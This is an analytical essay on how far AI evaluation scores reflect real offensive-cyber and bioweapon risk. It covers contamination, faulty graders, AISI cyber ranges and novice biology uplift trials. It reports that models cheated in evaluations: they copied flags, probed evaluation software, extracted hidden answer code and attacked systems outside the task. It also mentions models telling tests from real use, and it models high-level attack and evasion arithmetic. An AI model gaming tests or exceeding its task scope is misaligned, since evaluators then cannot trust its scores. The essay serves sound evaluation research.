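The gains in the first two rows are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. HealthBench is stronger evidence, because a budget over 600 times larger barely changed the result. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

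An experiment in the study supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but by only nine points when it was not. The paper also counted an attempt as solved if any answer in it was correct. Without feedback, someone using the model would have to work out which answer was correct.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a test of ten leading models. Longer runs stopped helping after a point, and parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answers. The test excluded methods like those AISI relied on to compress an agent's notes during a long run. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. Beyond a certain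 length, using the same tokens for several fresh attempts worked better than extending a single run.

Wei and colleagues note that an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, and AISI's cyber tasks likewise gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded. The large gains from extra tokens are therefore plausible for much offensive work, though an intruder gets no such signal about whether the defenders have noticed. Written biology tasks give a model much less to check its answers against, so larger budgets will probably add less there.

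Well-funded testers also have advantages that most criminals lack. AISI ran its December 2026 test of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary users cannot do, and it gives agents up to 100 million tokens on its ranges. A criminal who has to get past the safeguards and has no specialist staff may well get less from the same model. Older scores are less reassuring because, as AISI acknowledges, it used less computing than it could have for the Trends Report and did not always build a scaffold for the task.

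Safety precautions can also make a test less like a real attack. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because an attacker would have it. After agents misused that access, AISI announced tighter controls and real-time monitoring in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the controls block tools an agent would have used, future scores could understate what an attacker with unrestricted internet access would get from the model.

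## When do scores overstate what a model can do?

A test can make a model look more capable than it is, most simply when the model's training data included the answers. Other faults, such as a small token budget or a weak scaffold, make a model look less capable than it is.

### Answers the model has already seen

Developers train models on public text that can include a benchmark's tasks and solutions, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in a widely used set of 500 bugs from open-source software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original human fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description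 never mentioned, but GPT-5.2 had information about it from the software's release notes.

Hacking benchmarks can also be contaminated, because many reuse challenges from old contests whose solutions are online. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live contests with unpublished challenges. The agents solved 6.3% of these, compared with 14.4% of an older public set. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the live challenges may have been harder. When the researchers told agents not to use anything they knew about the old challenges, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The models were weak by late-2026 standards, so these percentages may not apply to newer models.

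*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes contamination as a problem for all the field's benchmarks. It reports that some models wrote out an entire hacking session in one response, including the computer's replies, and ended with a flag memorized in training. Private tasks like AISI's largely avoid this problem.

### Breaking the rules of the test

A model can also look up the answer during the test. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one agent, its success rate on the old challenges rose from about 13% to 24%. They counted 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. Blocking internet access would prevent this but make the test somewhat less realistic.

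In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models did this kind of thing in its own cyber tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching for solutions online, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI did not prompt any of the five models to cheat, but all of them tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

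| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because AISI searched the transcripts with a language model, which may have missed some cases. They also count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. AISI's staff read transcripts from all its published capability evaluations and know of no successful cheating in the reported results. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them would not have been enough.

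Estimates of how much shortcuts inflate scores vary widely, partly because researchers use different standards of proof. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman at CAISI searched old test records for cheating and had people confirm each success. The model had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the task is to exploit a known software flaw.

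In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on 240 public challenges and traced the origin of 1,056 correct flags, looking for proof of an attack rather than proof of cheating. The record showed a working attack for 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the challenge had left the flag where the agent could read it. Counting only flags from working attacks would lower each model's score by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points.

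On Cybench, 31% of the flags the agents found were unsupported. The agents found a flag in only about 36% of runs, so unsupported flags made up about 11% of runs, far more than CAISI's 0.3%, which is a minimum. Milner and colleagues tested newer models and also counted exposed flags that a search for cheating could overlook. Their figure may be somewhat too high because, as they acknowledge, a real exploit can look like a shortcut on very easy challenges.

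### Faulty graders and tidy tasks

An automated grader checks for a sign that the model has completed the task, and sometimes a model can produce that sign without doing the work. In one CVE-Bench task, the model had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. CAISI found that a model had overloaded the server instead, and the grader accepted this. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent researchers built to exploit such weaknesses scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task. Ordinary models may not exploit the same weaknesses, but the graders would still give them credit if they did.

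Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the instructions. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. The best models had scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken tasks.

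Even a grader that works as designed may accept unusable work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. METR does not consider the result a fundamental limit, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

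An attacker would have little reason to care about these rejections when they concerned coding style, but would care when the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. Offensive tasks can also be simpler than real attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model is told that there is a flaw to find, while an attacker looking at an unfamiliar program does not know whether it has one.

### Three time horizons for one model

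Rule-breaking had an unusually large effect on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one software task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
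|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

All three ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated have problems. Counting the run as a failure can make the model's time horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

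How cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Using METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, those rates give horizons of about 10, 22 and 43 hours. METR's real estimates vary even more with how cheating is counted, partly because the slope of the curve also changes when long tasks switch from failure to success.

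The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors on software and research tasks. A chart showing only the 11.3-hour figure would suggest much more certainty than METR had. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the same model might get a different time horizon with different instructions.

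### One attempt or the best of many

Testers can also make a model look stronger by reporting its best attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with a known probability p, pass@k is simply

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Mythos Preview "can complete" The Last Ones, for example, but its first checkpoint did so in only three of ten attempts, so an attacker with a single attempt should expect to fail.

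The formula applies to a single task, not to a benchmark average, because some tasks may defeat the model every time.

The 97% figure applies to an attacker who searches for flaws offline, where failed attempts have no consequences. Such an attacker would need about three attempts on average to succeed once.

On a live network, a failed attempt can raise an alarm. Suppose each failure has a chance a of alerting defenders who then shut the intruder out, and the intruder keeps trying until one side wins. The chance of success is then

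p / (p + a × (1 − p))

If p is 30%, the intruder succeeds about 68% of the time when one failure in five leads to a shutout, 46% when half do, and 30% when all do. Attackers who don't mind which victim they hit have better odds. If they make one attempt against each of ten similar companies, they have about a 97% chance of breaking into at least one, provided the outcomes are independent and the companies don't warn each other.

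### Does breaking the rules show offensive skill?

In some cases, it is reasonable to argue that a model that gets around a test has shown the ability the test was meant to find, because attackers don't follow rules. If a model breaks into the system that runs the evaluation, it has carried out a real intrusion, possibly a harder one than the task required. Treating that run as a plain failure would discard important evidence. Incidents in which agents reached real systems outside their tests provide similar evidence.

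The reply is much weaker when the shortcut exists only because of the test. Copying a flag from a contestant's website takes some search skill, but a company's network has no published solution with the password in it. CAISI's definition of solution contamination depends on whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. By that standard, looking up a published exploit for a known flaw could be legitimate, but finding the answer in a configuration file left behind in the benchmark would not be. Real attackers also overload servers, but doing so doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw in question.

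How often a model tries to cheat is a poor measure of its capability. AISI found no clear link between the two and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. But CAISI cites an earlier experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more.

Testers can avoid much of the dispute by reporting rule-breaking separately from the main score and describing what the model did. They can also test for rule-breaking directly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents difficult assignments with opportunities to cheat, and AISI has a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their isolated test environments.

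### Do the errors cancel?

We have no good reason to expect errors that overstate capability to cancel errors that understate it, because they have different causes and their sizes vary from test to test. For instance, contamination inflates scores mainly on public benchmarks, while a token cap lowers them most on long tasks. A larger token budget can raise a model's legitimate score and also give it more chances to find a shortcut.

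Flawed problems pushed scores on SWE-bench Verified down, while contamination pushed them up, and both errors were large. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that had not seen the problems or their solutions in training could hardly score more than 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, but nobody could tell from it which error was larger, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

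Overstated scores also affect comparisons between models. When Milner and colleagues required proof of an attack, every model lost a similar number of points overall, but the rankings changed, more on some benchmarks than on others. Subtracting a standard correction from every score would therefore not fix these comparisons.

Errors that raise scores are also often easier to find than errors that lower them. A reviewer can often spot a copied flag or a fooled grader in the transcript, although a memorized answer is harder to recognize. A failure caused by poor elicitation may look just like a real inability. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Careful review therefore removes more of the upward error, so a reviewed score on private tasks,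 averaged over single attempts, is more likely to understate than overstate what the model can do on those tasks. An unreviewed score on a public benchmark could be too high or too low.

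## What stands between a cyber score and a successful attack on a real network?

Attackers need more than the skills that most cyber tests measure. Once inside a network, they have to stay unnoticed, keep control of compromised machines and get something of value out of them. A model could score highly on private tasks without cheating and still be unable to do much of this.

### The stages of an intrusion

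Security specialists often divide an attack into seven stages, using the Cyberattack Chain from the defense company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses these stages to look for gaps in how developers test models. It also draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The table lists the stages, with a rough judgment of how well today's tests cover each one.

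| Stage | What the attacker does | Coverage in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Partial: models scan simulated networks but seldom research a real organization and its staff |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | Good |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target, for example by email | Poor: even AISI's hardest range has no real users to deceive |
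| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | Good |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Partial: few tests check whether the foothold would survive a clean-up |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | Poor: the tester supplies the attacking machine |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, locks or destroys something | Poor: most tests end when the model finds a flag or gains control |

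Staying undetected matters at every stage, so it has no separate row. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators focused heavily on exploitation but often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access over time), even though models showed significant potential in all three.

Tests rarely measure whether a model can run an attacker's infrastructure, because the tester provides that infrastructure. A real attacker needs servers, internet addresses and accounts that investigators can't easily trace, and has to replace them when providers shut them down. An attacker who relies on a closed model may also lose access to it during the attack if the developer notices and bans the account.

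Most tests also stop before the attacker gains anything. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network, but the last stage it counts is typically control of the domain, the group of accounts and computers that a company's Windows administrators manage together. A criminal would still have to find data worth stealing or systems worth locking, persuade the victim to pay, and collect the money without being identified. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber services, has a commercial interest in the claim.

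### Which stages are costly

Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it significantly hinders the attacker, which also gives defenders a better chance to interrupt the attack. To find the bottlenecks, they analyzed records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage requires. They are mainly concerned that AI could greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding stages. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, and such demands have kept complex attacks out of reach for all but well-funded groups.

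The stages that AI doesn't improve limit how much cheaper it can make an attack. Suppose an operation costs $100,000: $50,000 for finding and exploiting flaws, $30,000 for infrastructure and staying hidden, and $20,000 for turning access into money. A model that cuts the first cost by 90% reduces the total to $55,000. If a later model cuts the remaining $5,000 by 90%, it saves only another $4,500. The later model might have far better exploitation scores, but the attack would cost almost as much as before.

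In the DeepMind team's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that AI mostly gave attackers more speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is based on a model now far behind the frontier, so it needs checking against newer evidence.

### How small failure rates add up

A long attack needs many steps to go right in a row. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

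pⁿ

At 95% reliability per step, a 32-step attack works about 19% of the time. At 99%, it works about 72% of the time. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only four percentage points.

The Last Ones, an AISI range, has 32 steps. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in six of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, the success rate per step would be about 96.3% for the earlier checkpoint and 98.4% for the later one. These figures are rough, but they show how a small gain on each step can double the number of completed attacks.

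AI was still clearly weak at multi-step work in 2025. In a hacking contest that April, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and kept up with human teams on simple, one-step problems, but did far worse than the humans on the final multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

The formula underestimates the model's chance of success if the model can notice a mistake and try again. A model that is 80% reliable at each step and gets one try per step would complete all 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. With up to three tries per step, it would succeed about 77% of the time.

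On a monitored network, however, each try may alert the defenders, even if it succeeds. If that chance is d, and the model retries until it succeeds or the defenders shut it out, its chance of getting through one step is

q = 1 − d / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − p))

and its chance of completing the attack is qⁿ. For 32 steps, this gives:

| Chance that a try alerts defenders | Attack succeeds if 80% of tries work | Attack succeeds if 99% of tries work |
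|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 72% |
| 2% | 45% | 52% |
| 5% | 13% | 19% |

When a model can retry, making it more reliable helps only a little. At a 2% chance of detection, raising reliability from 80% to 99% increases the attack's success rate by seven percentage points, while halving the chance of detection increases it by 22. Real detection is less consistent, since defenders miss some alerts and react late to others, and some steps are far easier to detect than others. But the calculation shows why results from an unmonitored network can't be assumed to hold on a monitored one.

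### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber ranges have become more realistic during 2026. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and the model starts with access to the network. Published estimates of the time a person would need range from 14 to 20 hours. According to teiss' *Chaos or control*, no public model had finished the range as of late March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The formula's d was zero in AISI's April tests because they involved no security team, no live monitoring and no penalty for setting off a defense, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

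A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview first completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in May. Cooling Tower extended the tests to physical equipment, but the designers had planted a route to the goal in both ranges, so there was one for the model to find.

Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in the tests AISI reported on 1 December, has stronger security and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate administrative groups, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and reserves a workstation for administrators. The computers run software meant to detect and block attacks. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps.

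The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defense, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

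The models started without login details for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of the research network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-6 Astra had a median cost per success of $429 and a median run time of 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

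A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so 12 successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. Even so, results this consistent suggest that the models can recover from mistakes during a long attack. AISI's technical report supports this with its observation that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

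### What made Zero Energy easier than a real attack

The most important flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to break into one of the company's outward-facing computers first. It calls the actual starting point "assumed compromise", so the result is little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The router doesn't fully explain the result, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

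The range also had no security team. The protective software could block an action, but no human or AI investigated its alerts or shut the intruder out. A 42-hour run was therefore little more likely to be stopped than a five-hour one, which would not be true at a company that monitors its network around the clock.

The range also lacked some protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer, because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move from one machine to the next, so this may have removed a real obstacle. The systems were also missing security updates from September 2026 onwards.

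The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organizations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a real company. These differences could have made the test easier or harder. Cloud services would have required other techniques, but real employees fall for deceptive emails, and old systems often have unpatched flaws.

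The models also had a narrow goal, which was to recover the stored form of one administrator's password. They did not have to find the valuable research, copy it off the network or profit from it. They also ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

Other conditions limited the models' performance. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. AISI notes that a person directing the agent could also have improved the results. However, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

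In the NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh argues that progress at this rate changes the risk calculation for every organization. But Infosecurity Magazine quotes him warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

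### Tests on real software

AISI's testers still designed the network that the models attacked. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, carried out a separate assessment that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber tests, the model gets a security objective on a real system, with no planted flaw and no known route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment also included multi-stage attack scenarios and shorter tasks.

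| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular predicted the difficulty levels of the FrontierCyber challenges, and the results don't match the predictions well. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges than on the medium or hard ones. The overall improvement is therefore more informative than the level a model reached, although the complete failure on elite challenges suggests that the elite label, at least, reflects real difficulty.

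During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which Irregular is reporting to the organizations responsible for the affected products. One let the model run its own code through a common web browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, as it ordinarily is, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

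Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Evaluators have no common definition of "hardened", so this may not contradict AISI, which calls Zero Energy a hardened network. The definition matters because the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it, also refers to "hardened targets". Listing the protections that were switched on is more informative than calling a target hardened.

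### Is staying undetected now the main obstacle?

GPT-6 Astra clearly outscored its predecessor on almost everything Irregular tested except evasion, where the result barely changed. If models can already find flaws and link the steps of a long attack, avoiding detection may now be what limits them.

The evasion score is thin evidence because it probably depends on a handful of challenges. Irregular's short tasks comprise only 22 challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once and succeeded every time in the two areas other than evasion, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been about evasion. Its evasion average of 52% may therefore combine some forms of detection that it usually avoids with others that it never avoids. If so, its chances on a real network would depend heavily on which kind the defenders use.

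Tests with active defenders would be more direct, but few results are public. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own defensive technology, so its figures need independent confirmation. They do, however, fit the arithmetic above, in which even a small chance of detection at each step stops many long attacks.

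A model can also become harder to stop by working faster, even if it gets no better at hiding. Suppose the defenders have a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would have about an 11% chance of finishing before they shut it out. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance rises to about 45%, and for its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, it is about 76%. This assumes that working faster doesn't make the intruder easier to notice in any given hour, which may be wrong. According to Diario TI, Haigh says that attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time.

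A stronger objection is that many organizations barely monitor their networks. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK companies on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

The NCSC's annual report gives some support for this. It found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. ITPro's article on the report, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, quotes a security executive frustrated that default passwords and exposed systems are still a problem. The NCSC's warning service also notified 8,500 organizations of suspected compromises during the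 year, some of which presumably hadn't noticed anything themselves.

Human criminals with ordinary skills could already break into these networks, but they were limited by the labor each attack required and the money they could make from it. Evasion and finding new flaws are not the main obstacles for an attacker who is content with such targets. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but their attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion from much weaker models in 2025. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally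 changing what attackers want.

Attackers who can break in more cheaply don't automatically make more money, because they still have to sort through stolen files, deal with victims and move the payments. AI may help with that work too, but the ranges don't test whether it can. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that if attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or insiders.

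Evasion is therefore probably the main obstacle when the target watches its network closely and responds quickly, as a bank or a defense ministry might. High exploitation scores are weak evidence of how models would fare against such targets, but they are more worrying for organizations with weak passwords, old software and nobody reading the alerts. AISI has announced that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and a choice of starting positions, which should show whether models can get in from outside. AISI would have to add a security team to the range to test whether models can also get past one.

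## What stands between a biology score and a biological weapon?

Testers can run a whole simulated cyberattack on a network built for the purpose, but they can't make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, because that would be dangerous and illegal. They instead use written tasks and laboratory exercises with harmless materials, each of which covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

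An attacker would have to plan, acquire materials and equipment, do laboratory work, produce enough of the harmful agent, and deliver it. Written tests mainly cover planning and the part of laboratory work that people can put into words, such as choosing a method or working out why an experiment failed. They provide little evidence about whether someone could get the materials, and public results provide almost none about production or delivery. An attacker who fails at any stage has no working weapon, so a model that greatly improves planning may not change the outcome.

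### Skill learned by doing

Much of the disagreement about biology scores concerns tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A cook can read that dough should be kneaded until it is elastic, but still has to learn how elastic dough feels. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes keeping a culture free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

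*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* argues that models may be lowering both this barrier and that of formal expertise. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer follow-up questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. But the novices worked entirely on computers, so the study could not test their manual skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. They argue that common biology benchmarks miss hands-on skill, and that demonstrations may teach it better than text does. Participants in both arms of the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

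The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of expertise. Some of what experts know, such as the usual reasons a method fails, is unwritten, but a model may be able to put it into words. Practical skills, such as keeping a steady hand, take practice even with a model's help. Some of these skills may be easier to acquire than people thought. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which researchers traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded.

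### From virology questions to attack plans

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others to get it right. Random guessing on a question with five statements would therefore succeed about 3% of the time (1/2⁵).

Expert virologists scored only about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The low score reflects the strict marking and the time limit as well as the difficulty of the questions, so it doesn't show how often virologists are wrong at work. But the same marking applied to the models, and METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

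The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, therefore treats that model's score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The report gives results only for the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't require images. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

In the computer-based study, novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology test, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Experts scored 22.2%, but they worked under a time limit that may have lowered their score.

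Across all eight sets of tasks, the study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

The exception was a long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, which the researchers considered statistically similar. They suspect that handing out the paper removed much of the models' advantage. If so, the models' benefit on other tasks may have come partly from finding and sorting the literature. Incomplete instructions and some model refusals also affected this task, so the evidence is weak.

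AISI tested something closer to laboratory work by asking non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean 54% of the model group did, with an interval of 41% to 66%. Even 41% would be a large improvement, but someone would still have to carry out the protocol.

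In planning trials, participants outline how they would carry out an attack, and experts grade the plans. These trials cover more of the operation than a protocol does, but they still produce only a document. Two early trials found that AI assistance had little effect. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI's trial with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement with GPT-4. An exercise by RAND, an American policy research organization, found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

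Those trials used models that are now very old. Anthropic later found notable uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in its own trials of how someone might acquire a biological weapon. But earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, so a few unusually able people could have changed the result. According to the computer-based study, companies' trials also usually test one model at a time, while a real attacker could compare answers from several.

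### The randomized laboratory trial

The most realistic public evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

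The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their materials from an inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The group with access to models could choose among the leading ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

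The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers had chosen this outcome in advance, and the models made no detectable difference to it:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

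The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance. If models had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The gap was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because people may have decided whether to keep attending based on how well their work was going. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days earlier.

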